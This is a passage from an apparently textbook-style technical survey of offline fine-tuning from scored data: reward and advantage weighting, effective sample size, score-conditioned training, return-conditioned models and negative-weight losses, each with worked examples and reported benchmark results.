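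They fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 curated reasoning examples. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples had scored 56.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, 94.4% on MATH500 and 60.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The importance-weighted version scored 66.7%, 94.8% and 64.1%. The AIME gain is three problems out of only 30, and the GPQA gain is about seven questions.

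The lever example doesn't explain these gains well. All 1,000 examples counted as successes, and a different model had written them. Qin and Springenberg couldn't compute that model's probabilities, so they used their own starting model as π_ref. The ratio then measures how much more likely an example has become since training began, and contains no information about how often the other model failed.

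Other work points to the same risk of drift. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that a token-by-token version of the repair trained much like the paper's own method but ended with lower scores. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) examines a related method that weights each token by the model's current probability for it. That method also has a tighter bound than ordinary fine-tuning, but it is unstable, which the paper attributes to having nothing to keep the model near its starting point. Adding a small KL penalty improved results in mathematics, medicine and code.

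Qin and Springenberg also tested graded scores on simulated robots. They kept the top 10% of recorded runs and used overlapping groups, so that runs in the top 2% appeared three times as often as those near the 10% cutoff. On data of mixed quality, this raised the scores on three tasks from 35.1, 79.0 and 58.8 with plain filtering to 39.3, 84.9 and 66.2. Adding importance weights raised them further to 40.9, 85.0 and 75.8. Implicit Q-learning, which learns a value function, scored 44.2, 94.7 and 73.9, which was better on the first two tasks. When all the data came from expert controllers, neither kind of weighting made a clear difference.

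### Exponential weights

When raw scores are used as weights, the effect of training depends on where zero falls on the scale. If every score in the running example were 9 points higher, the weights would range only from 9.1 to 9.9, and training would raise the expected score by less than 0.01 instead of 0.20. Scores from a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons have no natural zero, and some may be negative, so they make poor weights in raw form.

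Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal formulated reward-weighted regression for robot control in 2007. Its usual form sets g(r) = exp(r/β), which avoids both problems because the weights are always positive and adding a constant to all scores multiplies every weight by the same number.

As with any weights in the common loss, the best policy is μ · g, rescaled, which is π* if the reference model produced the data. Call this policy p, and let Z(x) be the average weight of a prompt's responses, so that p(y|x) = μ(y|x) · exp(r/β)/Z(x). The prompt's contribution to the loss is then

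−Z(x) · Σ p(y|x) · log π(y|x) = Z(x) · KL(p ‖ π) + constant

The minimum is at π = p, and Z(x) sets how much the prompt counts relative to others.

At β = 0.5, the weights of A to D are 1.22, 2.23, 4.06 and 6.05. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.489, 0.668, 0.811 and 0.605, which add up to 2.572. Dividing each product by this sum gives 0.19, 0.26, 0.32 and 0.24, which are the probabilities of A to D under π* at the same temperature.

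*DRIFT*, a 2026 method for multi-turn tasks, uses this equivalence. It collects interactions from a fixed reference policy, turns their final scores into weights and trains by weighted likelihood. In the paper's experiments, it matched or beat multi-turn reinforcement-learning baselines.

### What a baseline changes

Advantage-weighted regression, from 2019, weights each example by exp((r − b(x))/β), where b(x) is a baseline for the prompt, such as the average score of its responses. Yi and Song's agent controller uses this method. The weight factors into exp(r/β) · exp(−b(x)/β), and the second factor is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the weights are normalized within each prompt. The baseline therefore changes the balance between prompts but not the target distribution for each prompt.

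That balance can be very uneven. Suppose the second prompt's answers, which score 0.01, 0.04, 0.07 and 0.09, occur in the same proportions as A to D. With β = 0.1 and no baseline, the first prompt has about 680 times the total weight of the second. Subtracting each prompt's average score reduces the factor to 20. A baseline of β · log Z(x) would make the two total weights equal, and a trainer with several scored answers per prompt can estimate it from the average of exp(r/β). With only one answer per prompt, the baseline has to come from a model that predicts scores.

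A model flexible enough to fit every prompt exactly would learn the same distribution over responses with any of these baselines. Real models share parameters across prompts and train for a limited number of steps, so they fit the heavily weighted prompts better. Without a baseline, these are usually the easy prompts, where high scores are common.

With raw scores, subtracting a baseline does change the target. In the running example, using r − 0.39 gives A a weight of −0.29 and B a weight of almost zero. Dropping the negative weights gives C 53% of the probability, D 44% and B 3%. The average score is then 0.78 at a divergence of 1.11 nats, slightly better on both measures than the filter at 0.5, which reaches 0.77 at 1.20 nats. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) treats the baseline as a setting that moves a method between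 supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

### When the model cannot fit the target

When the trained model can't represent the target policy π*, exponentially weighted likelihood and the KL-penalised objective lead to different policies, even with data from the reference model. Weighted likelihood minimises KL(π* ‖ π), an average over the target's responses that becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to some of them. Policy-gradient methods follow the gradient of the KL-penalised objective, so they minimise KL(π ‖ π*). This average is over the model's own responses, and it becomes very large if the model often gives responses that the target almost never would.

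Suppose a small model can't distinguish A from D and has to give them equal probability. At β = 0.1 the target is 0.1% A, 1.6% B, 20.9% C and 77.4% D. The two methods would end up here:

| | A | B | C | D | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target π* | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.209 | 0.774 | 0.85 |
| Weighted likelihood | 0.387 | 0.016 | 0.209 | 0.387 | 0.54 |
| Policy gradient | 0.101 | 0.056 | 0.743 | 0.101 | 0.64 |

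Weighted likelihood puts probability on D even though the model then gives the worst answer 39% of the time. The policy gradient moves most of the probability to C, which the model can produce without also producing A. For the same reason, a small model that imitates excellent but difficult solutions may learn to write something that only resembles them.

Weighted likelihood has two advantages in return. It needs only averages over recorded responses, whereas the other divergence needs either new responses from the current model or importance weights on the recorded ones. It also learns from good responses to which the model currently assigns very low probability. A policy gradient method would almost never sample such a response, and an importance weight would shrink its contribution almost to nothing.

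*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes a related drawback of training only on positive weights. The loss is bounded and the model quickly learns to imitate the weighted data, but nothing pushes it away from bad responses. It therefore stays closer to the behaviour policy, which limits how much it can improve without new data.

### How many examples carry the weight

A small β can leave most of a dataset with almost no influence. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

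n_eff = (Σ g)² / Σ g²

n_eff equals the number of examples when all weights are equal, and is close to 1 when one weight is much larger than the rest combined. The table applies several weightings to 100 examples in the reference proportions (40 of A, 30 of B, 20 of C and 10 of D).

| Weight g(r) | Average score | KL from π_ref (nats) | Effective number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0 | 100 |
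| exp(r/1) | 0.47 | 0.04 | 92 |
| exp(r/0.5) | 0.56 | 0.17 | 73 |
| r | 0.59 | 0.27 | 66 |
| 1 if r ≥ 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0.77 | 1.20 | 30 |
| exp(r/0.1) | 0.85 | 1.54 | 16 |

At β = 0.1, the ten examples of D get 77% of the weight. In a real dataset these would be ten different texts, and the model would learn their accidental features, such as their length or recurring phrases, along with whatever made them good. Several passes over the data make this worse.

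Scoring errors also matter more when β is lower. If one of the 40 examples of A wrongly receives a score of 0.9, its weight grows fivefold at β = 0.5, and A's share of the target rises from 19% to 20%. At β = 0.1, its weight grows almost 3,000-fold, and A's share rises from 0.1% to 7%.

Small random scoring errors that follow the same distribution for every answer distort the target less than they would with a filter, because on average they inflate every answer's weight by the same factor, which cancels. However, they make the weights more uneven. In a large dataset, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 would cut the effective number of examples at β = 0.1 from 16 per 100 to about 6.

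The trainer can calculate n_eff before training, both for each prompt and for the whole dataset. If it is too low, the trainer can raise β, cap the largest weights or choose a better baseline. With 100 examples of each of the two prompts above and β = 0.1, n_eff is 16 out of 200 without a baseline and 55 with the baseline that balances the prompts. Capping makes training more stable but changes the target, because all responses whose weights would exceed the cap get the same weight.

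### Dropping below-average responses

*Leftover Lunch* (Baheti, Lu and colleagues, 2024) combines several of these ideas in a method called Advantage-Leftover Lunch RL, or A-LoL. The method first fine-tunes a reference model on the data. A small network on top of that model then learns to predict the average score of the model's responses to each prompt, using responses generated once on a separate set of prompts. An example's advantage is its recorded score minus this prediction. A-LoL discards examples with a negative advantage, samples the rest in proportion to their advantages, and multiplies the gradient by a clipped importance weight.

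The main experiment used 143,000 conversations from a dataset on helpful and harmless assistants. Each conversation had one response that people preferred and one they rejected. Baheti and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B with each method three times and scored the results with a reward model larger than the one used in training. The score-based methods used only the preferred responses, and A-LoL discarded about a third of those.

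| Method | Average reward | Average response length |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 51.9 | 43.3 |
| Weighting by raw score | 54.8 | 42.7 |
| A-LoL without importance weights | 56.4 | 40.7 |
| A-LoL | 57.3 | 42.3 |
| A-LoL with token-level importance weights | 57.6 | 40.1 |
| DPO | 58.6 | 66.7 |

Using the scores at all gave the largest gain, 2.9 points. Switching to advantages and dropping the negative ones added 1.6 points, and importance weights added about one more. The averages varied by 0.3 to 0.8 points between training runs, so the last gain is the least certain.

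DPO had the highest reward of the methods in the table, but also the longest responses. GPT-4 judged A-LoL's responses more helpful than the dataset's preferred responses 54% of the time, and DPO's 41% of the time. For human judges the figures were 53% and 48%, but there were fewer than 140 comparisons for each method, too few to tell whether the methods differ.

In a second experiment, Baheti and colleagues tested the effect of bad data by training a 355-million-parameter chatbot on 87,000 downvoted Reddit replies and another on 88,000 upvoted ones. The score was the sum of five automatic measures, including fluency, safety and the predicted chance of upvotes. Weighting by raw score raised the average from 2.87 to 2.93 with the downvoted training data and from 2.93 to 2.97 with the upvoted data. A-LoL with token-level importance weights reached 3.18 and 3.28, respectively. Raw weights probably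 did little because the scores were large compared with the differences between them, as in the running example with 9 added to every score.

By this measure, the chatbot trained on the downvoted set was thus better than the one trained with raw-score weighting on the upvoted set. A-LoL discarded 48% of the downvoted replies and 36% of the upvoted ones, which means that many downvoted replies were better than what the reference model would have written. However, the same five measures were used for both training and testing, so it remains unclear whether people would prefer the chatbot's replies.

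### Weighting whole conversations

*Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025) applies the lower bound to conversations of several turns. The probability of a conversation includes terms for the other party's replies, but these terms don't depend on the trained model, so they become part of the constant. The remaining terms are the log-probabilities of the model's own turns, each multiplied by the score of the whole conversation.

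Mukherjee and colleagues' method Refit uses the raw score as the weight. It can run on a fine-tuning service that doesn't accept weights, because repeating an example has the same effect as weighting it. An example with a weight of 2.3, for instance, appears twice with probability 0.7 and three times with probability 0.3. Their other method, Swift, standardises the scores of several conversations about the same question. About half the weights are then negative, so the lower bound no longer holds. For Swift, they prove only a limit on the approximation error, and that limit can be large when the model moves far from the data.

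They tested both on six question-answering datasets, with 500 three-turn conversations for each. The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and GPT-4o scored every conversation. The baselines learned from the same conversations. One of them, STaR-GATE, fine-tunes on only the highest-scoring ones, so it shows how weighting compares with filtering. When the model wrote out its thinking before each reply, Refit's average accuracy was 6.1 percentage points higher than STaR-GATE's, and Swift's was 8.6 points higher. Without written thinking, these leads shrank to 0.1 and 2.1 points. Standard errors on single datasets were mostly between two and four points.

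The scores that the methods were optimising are less consistent with these results. With written thinking, GPT-4o gave Swift's conversations a lower average score than the untrained model's on three of the six datasets, although Swift answered more questions correctly on all six. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options, the untrained model got 28% right, close to guessing, yet GPT-4o rated its accuracy higher than every trained model's. Part of the gain in accuracy therefore probably came from learning to state a final answer in the form the checker expected. Filtering also teaches this, so it can't explain why weighting did better than filtering with written thinking, but it does make the gains over the untrained model look larger than they are.

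### Image diffusion models

The same weights work for diffusion models, which generate images and whose exact log π is hard to compute. Training adds random noise ε to an image, and the model learns to predict ε from the noisy image x_t, the noise level t and the caption c. The usual loss is the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖², which can replace −log π in the weighted loss to give Σ g(r) · ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖². The best prediction under squared error is an average over the images that could have produced x_t, and the weights make high-scoring images count for more in that average. A model that fits this weighted average exactly therefore generates images in proportion to μ · g, as a language model would. The formula for the effective sample size is also the same. Importance weights are harder to carry over because they require the ratio of two image probabilities, and the denoising error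 gives only an approximation to each.

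## Conditioning the model on the score

Conditional training adds each example's score to the text as a label and trains the model on every example at full weight, whereas filtering and weighting use the score to decide how much the model learns from each example. At inference, the label for high-scoring text goes before the response, and the model writes the kind of text that followed this label in training.

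### Labels in the training text

In the version Korbak and colleagues tested, a scorer rates each sentence of prose or line of code in a document. Segments that score at or above a threshold get a special "good" token in front of them, and the rest get a "bad" token. The model then trains by maximum likelihood on all of the text, including the labels. To generate text, the user starts with the "good" token.

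For a prompt x, a label c and a response y, the loss has two parts:

−log π(c, y|x) = −log π(c|x) − log π(y|x, c)

The first part trains the model to predict the label, and the second trains it to write text that fits the label.

Labelling segments worked much better than labelling whole documents. With segment labels, the model can learn one abusive sentence in an otherwise harmless document as bad text and the rest as good. Korbak and colleagues also left the label off 1% of sentences at random, which slightly improved general ability, perhaps because ordinary text has no labels. During generation, they set the probability of the "bad" token to zero so the model could not insert that label and continue from it. Introducing labels after pretraining is harder. In their fine-tuning runs, both behaviour and general ability got worse over the first 100 million tokens.

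In the running example, suppose the data comes from the reference model and the threshold is 0.5. By Bayes' rule, a model that fits the labelled data exactly has

π(y|x, good) = π_ref(y|x) · P(good|x, y) / P(good|x)

P(good|x, y) is 1 for C and D and 0 for A and B, and P(good|x) is 0.3. After the "good" label, the model therefore answers C with probability 0.2/0.3 = 2/3 and D with probability 1/3. After the "bad" label, it answers A 57% of the time and B 43%. The ideal policy after the "good" label is the same as with a filter, but the network also learns from the text a filter would reject.

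### Bins, numbers and words

Reducing a continuous score to two labels discards most of its information. One remedy is to use more labels, such as one for each decile of the scores. This allows more specific requests but leaves fewer examples for each label.

Another remedy is to give the model the numerical score. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) did this for games and simulated robots. Its model reads a sequence of returns-to-go, states and actions, where the return-to-go is the sum of all rewards still to come. It learns to predict each action from what precedes it. At inference, the user sets a target return, and the program subtracts each reward as it arrives. If the target is 10 and the first action earns 3, the next action is conditioned on 7. A chatbot's response usually gets one score at the end, so the return-to-go stays the same throughout the response, and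 the method becomes conditional training with a numerical label.

A numerical target gives only imprecise control over the return. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) trained a small network on runs from a mediocre controller and an expert one. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, a target of 100 produced a return of about 70, and a target of 110 produced about 105. The network could imitate either controller but could not produce behavior in between.

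The label can also be a written comment, as in Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*. A comment can distinguish an answer that is correct but repetitive from one that is concise but full of typos, even if both would score 0.8.

### What the rejected text adds

Chen and colleagues compared the Decision Transformer with imitation of only the highest-scoring part of the data. On simulated robots, where data was plentiful, imitating the top 10% gave an average score of 56.7, and the Decision Transformer 56.1. On Atari games, where they used only 1% of the available data, the Decision Transformer scored higher in Pong, Breakout and Seaquest, but not in Qbert. In Pong, it scored 106, compared with 3, 13 and 73 for imitating the top 10%, 25% and 40% of the data, and 85 for imitating all of it.

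These results suggest that low-scoring examples are most useful when good ones are scarce. A network can still learn from low-scoring examples how a game works or, in text, how to write grammatical sentences. In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) find the same trade-off in theory. If a filter keeps a tenth of the data, a model trained on the filtered data learns only from that tenth, whereas a conditioned model learns from all the examples. But the conditioned model has to represent a different policy for every score, which may require a larger network.

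### Choosing the target

When there are many possible scores, the developer has to choose which one to ask the model for. One option is satisficing, which means setting a fixed target that is good enough instead of aiming for the best result. If the label means a score of exactly 0.7, the model always answers C, although D is better. If it means a score of at least 0.5, the model behaves like the filter.

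A percentile target conditions the model on a score in, say, the top 10% of past scores. A quantiliser is a policy that chooses at random from the top fraction q of an ordinary distribution. No response can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in that distribution, which is one reason some researchers consider conditioning safer than direct optimisation. The percentile should be specific to the prompt, because a score in the top 10% of the whole dataset may be unattainable on a hard prompt. The model can estimate the percentile for a new prompt if it was also trained to predict the label.

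The target can also be random. The program draws a score r with probability proportional to P(r|x) · exp(r/β), where P(r|x) is how often responses to the prompt get that score, and then asks for a response with that score. Among responses that score r, the model gives y with probability π_ref(y|x)/P(r|x). Multiplying the two probabilities cancels P(r|x) and leaves

π_ref(y|x) · exp(r/β) / Z(x)

This is π*, the same target as with exponential weighting, but here the user can change β at inference instead of doing a new training run for each value.

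The table compares these choices. Its last column adds a fifth answer, E, which has a reference probability of one in 10,000 and wrongly receives a score of 2.

| Target | A | B | C | D | Expected score | Share of E, if added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| At least 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.77 | 0.03% |
| Top 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| Frequency × exp(score/0.1) | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.209 | 0.774 | 0.85 | 98% |

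The random target is by far the most sensitive to this error, because the exponential outweighs E's rarity. Clipping scores at 1 would reduce E's share from 98% to 0.2%. The fixed and percentile targets differ more if developers later add the model's own responses to the data, because the percentile target rises as the scores improve while the fixed target stays the same.

### Luck and skill

When outcomes are partly random, conditioning on a good outcome selects for luck, as the filter did in the two-lever example. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate this with a choice between a safe action and two gambles, all equally common in the data. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. One gamble gives a reward of 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that its average is −2.5, and the other never gives exactly 1. Of the recorded runs with a reward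 of 1, two thirds used the safe action and one third used a gamble. Even with unlimited data, a model that fits the data perfectly and receives a target of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, for an average reward of −0.17.

Even rare random events can greatly reduce performance. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, an action that usually succeeds is rare in the data, and one that usually fails is common. Suppose the first succeeds 99% of the time and makes up 1% of the data, while the second succeeds 1% of the time and makes up 99%. Each action then accounts for half of the recorded successes, so a model conditioned on success chooses the bad action half the time and succeeds only 50% of the time.

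Their main theorem limits how far the achieved return can fall below the target:

target − achieved return ≤ ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

H is the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. ε is the largest chance that a step turns out differently from its usual result, and α is the share of recorded runs that reach the target from a given starting point. The theorem also requires the target to fall by the amount of each reward received. In the example, H is 1, ε is 0.01 and α is 0.0198, so the limit is 0.53, close to the actual shortfall of 0.50. If ε is zero, as when a fixed program scores a single response, a model that exactly fits the data achieves its target, as long as the target occurs in the data for that prompt.

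Paster and colleagues prove that a target is reliably achievable only if conditioning on it leaves the environment's random behaviour unchanged. Their fix, ESPER, groups recorded runs by what the agent did. One network assigns the groups so that they help predict the agent's actions but do not help a second network predict what the environment will do next. ESPER then replaces each run's return with an average for its group and trains a conditional model on these averages. In the gambling example, only the safe action now has a target of 1.

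| Task (best possible = 1) | Conditioning on return | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Conservative Q-learning, the comparison method, learns a value function. When a language model's scorer is noisy, a simpler fix is to score each response several times and use the average as its label. Conversations are harder because another user might have replied differently to the same message.

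### Scores that the data rarely reaches

If the requested score never occurs in the data, P(score|x) is zero, so Bayes' rule gives no answer and the result depends on how the network generalises. Requesting such a score can work. In Seaquest, Chen and colleagues obtained higher returns than any in the data by asking for them. But Emmons and colleagues had to tune the target for each task, using values from 40 to 110, and they say that how to choose it without trying out the policy is an open problem. On data from random controllers, their return-conditioned networks averaged 3.8, compared with 10.1 for conservative Q-learning.

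Even when high scores are possible, they may be too rare to learn from. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a task with H steps in which the right action earns 1 at each step after the better first choice, but only 0.5 after the worse one. The behaviour policy takes the right action 10% of the time after the better choice and 50% of the time after the worse one, so most runs with a moderate return began with the worse choice. The target return must exceed H/2 to favour the better choice, and fewer than one run in 10^(H/2) achieves such a return. With 20 steps, that is less than one run in ten billion.

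Conditioning on the score of a whole run also makes it hard to combine good parts of different runs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this problem, known as trajectory stitching, the central limitation of decision transformers. Suppose some support chats diagnose a fault correctly but recommend the wrong repair, while others start with the fault already diagnosed and recommend the right one. Every chat that starts with an undiagnosed fault scores low, so the data contains no successful example to imitate from that starting point. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that conditioning can fail in this way even with unlimited data.

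Conditioning on something other than the score can help. In maze tasks that require such combinations, Emmons and colleagues' networks averaged 25.6 when conditioned on returns and 53.5 when conditioned on the location to reach. The best value-learning method scored 50.6. However, using a location as the label requires knowing what the reward is for, which is often unclear for text.

### Labels that the model ignores

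A label that carries little information has little effect. If random errors flip 30% of the labels in the running example, the share of C and D among answers after "good" falls from all to half. If errors flip 50%, the label carries no information, and the best predictor ignores it. A label that nearly every example shares also has little effect. When 99% of the text is labeled "good", asking for good text moves the policy by only 0.01 nats.

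The simplest check is to give the model the same prompts with opposite labels. Luo and colleagues did this on MATH500, using written feedback as the label. Their trained model solved 68.5% of the problems when conditioned on wholly positive feedback and 17.1% when conditioned on wholly negative feedback. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had no such training, scored 76.2% and 77.4% when its prompt said what feedback to expect, so the stated feedback made little difference. The trained model's low score also shows that conditional training does not remove bad behaviour, since anyone who can supply the negative label can still elicit it.

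### The feedback-conditional policy

Luo and colleagues call their method a feedback-conditional policy. They started with the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B and generated eight responses to each problem. They discarded problems on which all eight responses were right or all were wrong, then chose one correct and one incorrect response for each remaining problem. GPT-5-nano wrote feedback on both. They placed the feedback before the problem, between special markers, and trained the model to write the response that had received it. At inference, they put a positive comment drawn from a pool in the same place.

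An exact fit would give

π(y|x, c) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · p(c|x, y)

where p(c|x, y) is the chance that response y receives feedback c. For positive feedback c⁺, this is π* with a score of log p(c⁺|x, y) and β = 1. If the chance of praise equals each answer's score, the result is the same policy as under raw-score weighting.

Their proof for binary rewards assumes that all correct responses and no incorrect ones receive c⁺, and that the reference model gives nonzero probability to a correct response. The factor p(c⁺|x, y) is then 1 for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones, so conditioning on c⁺ removes every incorrect response. The resulting policy is always correct and therefore achieves the highest possible expected reward, as would any other distribution over correct responses.

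Offline, fine-tuning on correct responses alone did slightly better than the feedback-conditional policy. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the starting model averaged 27.0%, the feedback-conditional policy 28.8%, and the model fine-tuned on correct responses 30.4%. On three general reasoning benchmarks, the averages were 38.7%, 43.5% and 44.6%, respectively. Luo and colleagues attribute the gap to noise in the unfiltered data. The experiment used correctness to select the training responses and numerical scores to build the pool of positive comments, although they present the feedback-conditional method as needing no scores or filtering.

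They then continued training online. The model generated responses after positive comments, GPT-5-nano wrote new feedback on them, and the model trained on the new pairs. This raised the mathematics average to 38.7%, so most of the total gain came from new data. GRPO averaged 38.4%.

In the online stage, the targets also changed the model's behaviour in unintended ways. When the positive comments included praise for being concise, responses became shorter and shorter and training became unstable. After Luo and colleagues removed comments about length from the targets, responses grew longer.

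## Learning from low-scored examples without collapse

Filtering and weighted likelihood train with positive weights, so they lower the probability of a bad response only indirectly, by raising the probability of better ones. The losses in this section give bad responses negative weights, which lowers their probability directly. These losses use information that filtering discards, but training with them for too long can ruin the model.

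### The offline policy gradient

Suppose the dataset holds K scored responses to the same prompt. The leave-one-out advantage of response i is its score minus the average score of the others:

a_i = r_i − (1/(K − 1)) · Σ_{j≠i} r_j

The loss is −Σ a_i · log π(y_i|x). With one copy each of the answers A to D, the advantages a_i are −0.57, −0.17, 0.23 and 0.50. The advantages always sum to zero because each is K/(K − 1) times the difference between the response's score and the group average.

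In online training, this is a form of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, and subtracting a baseline b from the scores doesn't change the expected gradient. The subtraction only adds −b times the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total probability is always one.

The exact gradient is E_μ[w · (r − b) · ∇log π], where w = π(y|x)/μ(y|x). Like weighted likelihood, the offline loss omits w, so in general it gives the true gradient only while the policy π equals the behaviour policy μ. Once the two differ, the baseline b also affects which policy training produces.

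The running example shows how far the two can diverge. A network computes a number called a logit for each option, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities. Raising the logit of answer k by a small amount changes log π(y) by 1 − π(k) times that amount if y is k, and by −π(k) times that amount otherwise. With plenty of data and the average score r̄ as the baseline, the offline push on each logit is therefore

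μ(k) · (r_k − r̄)

The current policy doesn't appear in this expression, so the pushes stay the same throughout training. They are −0.116 for A, 0.003 for B, 0.062 for C and 0.051 for D. C gets a larger push than D because it is twice as common in the data. If each answer has its own logit, the expected score rises from 0.39 to about 0.73, then slowly falls towards 0.70 as the policy concentrates on C. The true gradient would lead to D and a score of 0.9.

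Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, analyse this drift in general. They define ρ as the ratio of total negative weight to total positive weight in the data. When ρ is below 1, training can settle at a stable policy. When ρ is 1, the logits usually drift forever, and when it is above 1, no stable policy exists. Leave-one-out advantages add up to zero, so their ρ is exactly 1.

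A small negative weight can be useful. Suppose a token comes next in 80% of right solutions and 60% of wrong ones. If we train on the right solutions alone, its probability settles at 80%. Adding the wrong ones with ρ = 0.25 raises that to 87%, and ρ = 0.5 raises it to 100%. At any higher ratio, the probability would have to exceed 100% to settle, so the logit grows without limit.

### Two ways to restore a resting point

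*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) examines when updates of this kind leave the best policy unchanged. It proves that, without a KL penalty, this requires importance weights on whole responses, which are very unstable for long texts. With a penalty, the trainer can instead replace each score r with r − β · log(π/π_ref) and use the group average of that quantity as the baseline. At the best policy, π*, the penalised score is β · log Z for every response, so every advantage is zero and training stops. The argument fails if random outside events, such as unpredictable tool output, affect the text.

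Lowering the baseline also helps. If the baseline is b − δ, the update gains the term δ · E_μ[∇log π], which is ordinary fine-tuning on all the data. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) interprets this term as imitation of an older policy's responses. In the running example, lowering the baseline from 0.39 to 0.1 raises A's weight to zero, so no weights are negative. Training then settles at 31% B, 41% C and 28% D, with an expected score of 0.66. This is lower than the temporary peak of 0.73, but reaching it doesn't depend on stopping at the right time.

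That baseline also discards the negative information about A. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* describes this trade-off for any baseline low enough to guarantee stability. Cao and colleagues show that a much smaller shift is useful when the KL penalty is in place. With a shift that shrinks as the dataset grows, their guarantee requires the data to cover only the policy that the trained model should match, whereas without a shift the data must cover every policy the model could represent.

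### Three penalties

Instead of changing the baseline, a trainer can change the penalty itself. Let p be the probability of a token that the model should avoid. The policy gradient maximises −log p, unlikelihood training maximises log(1 − p), and a probability-weighted loss maximises −p. Since the derivative of p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), they push the logit down by 1 − p, p and p(1 − p), respectively:

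| Probability of the bad token | −log p | log(1 − p) | −p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The first penalty gets stronger as the model becomes less likely to produce the bad token. Online training limits the damage because the model rarely samples such tokens. A fixed dataset repeats the same token every epoch, so −log p can grow without bound. Unlikelihood pushes hardest on likely bad tokens and fades as they become rare. The probability-weighted loss also fades, but it is slow to correct a bad token that the model is nearly certain to produce.

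All three penalties move the other tokens in the same proportions and differ only in strength. YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*, derive these proportions. If the penalised token has probability p_s, another token's probability p_i changes in proportion to

p_i · (p_s + p_i − C)

where C is the sum of all squared token probabilities. Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05, so that C is 0.535. Penalising one of the rare tokens raises only the most likely token. For every 0.010 that the penalised token loses, the second choice loses 0.008, the other rare token loses 0.003, and the top choice gains 0.021. Many such updates can make a model repeat whatever it already preferred.

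YSS and colleagues saw this in an online experiment that reused samples from slightly older versions of the model. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model only on negative updates to unlikely tokens, its reward often rose early, but its text eventually became repetitive. Negative updates to likely tokens made the text increasingly random. Training only on responses with positive advantages was stable and roughly matched a standard online method that also used responses with negative advantages.

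Penalties on whole responses need an adjustment for length. A 500-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.9 has a total probability of about 10⁻²³, so the penalties log(1 − π) and −π would have almost no effect on it. Unlikelihood training therefore applies the penalty to each token. Probability-weighted losses usually replace π(y|x) with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, π(y|x)^(1/T), where T is the number of tokens and the mean in this example is 0.9.

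However, the geometric mean protects individual tokens less. If one of the 500 tokens falls to a probability of 0.001, the mean falls only from 0.90 to 0.89. The loss keeps pushing that token down almost as hard as before, so this penalty can still suppress useful tokens.

### Fading the penalty on unlikely responses

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* gives right responses full weight and multiplies the update for each wrong one by π(y|x)/μ(y|x), capped at 1. The penalty shrinks as the wrong response becomes less likely under the current policy π than it was under the behaviour policy μ. Computing this ratio requires the behaviour policy's probabilities, which are easy to record when a known model wrote the data.

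In its tests, Llama 3 8B trained for one epoch on its own solutions to grade-school math problems. The plain offline gradient helped at first, but by the end most of the model's answers had no readable final result. Training on correct solutions alone was stable but reached much lower accuracy than the tapered method. The tapered method was most accurate when correct solutions had about 10% to 20% of the total initial weight, which corresponds to a ρ of four to nine. This is far above the limit in Huo and colleagues' analysis, but that limit assumes constant weights, and here the negative weights shrink during training.

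Huo and colleagues use a different taper, which needs no record of the behaviour policy. It leaves the penalty unchanged while a response is fairly likely under the current model and reduces it exponentially once −log π passes a threshold. They tested it by training a 0.5-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of right and wrong answers to Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given value. The model solved 15.7% of puzzles in at least one of eight attempts, compared with 14.4% for a version of the method above and 14.0% for training on right answers alone. Including wrong answers added less than two percentage points, and the 14.0% comes from the best setting in a sweep with only two runs per setting.

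### When right and wrong solutions share tokens

A wrong solution to a mathematics problem often uses the same equation and variables as a correct one and takes several correct steps before its error. Penalizing the whole solution also lowers the probability of those correct steps. This interference is usually called gradient entanglement.

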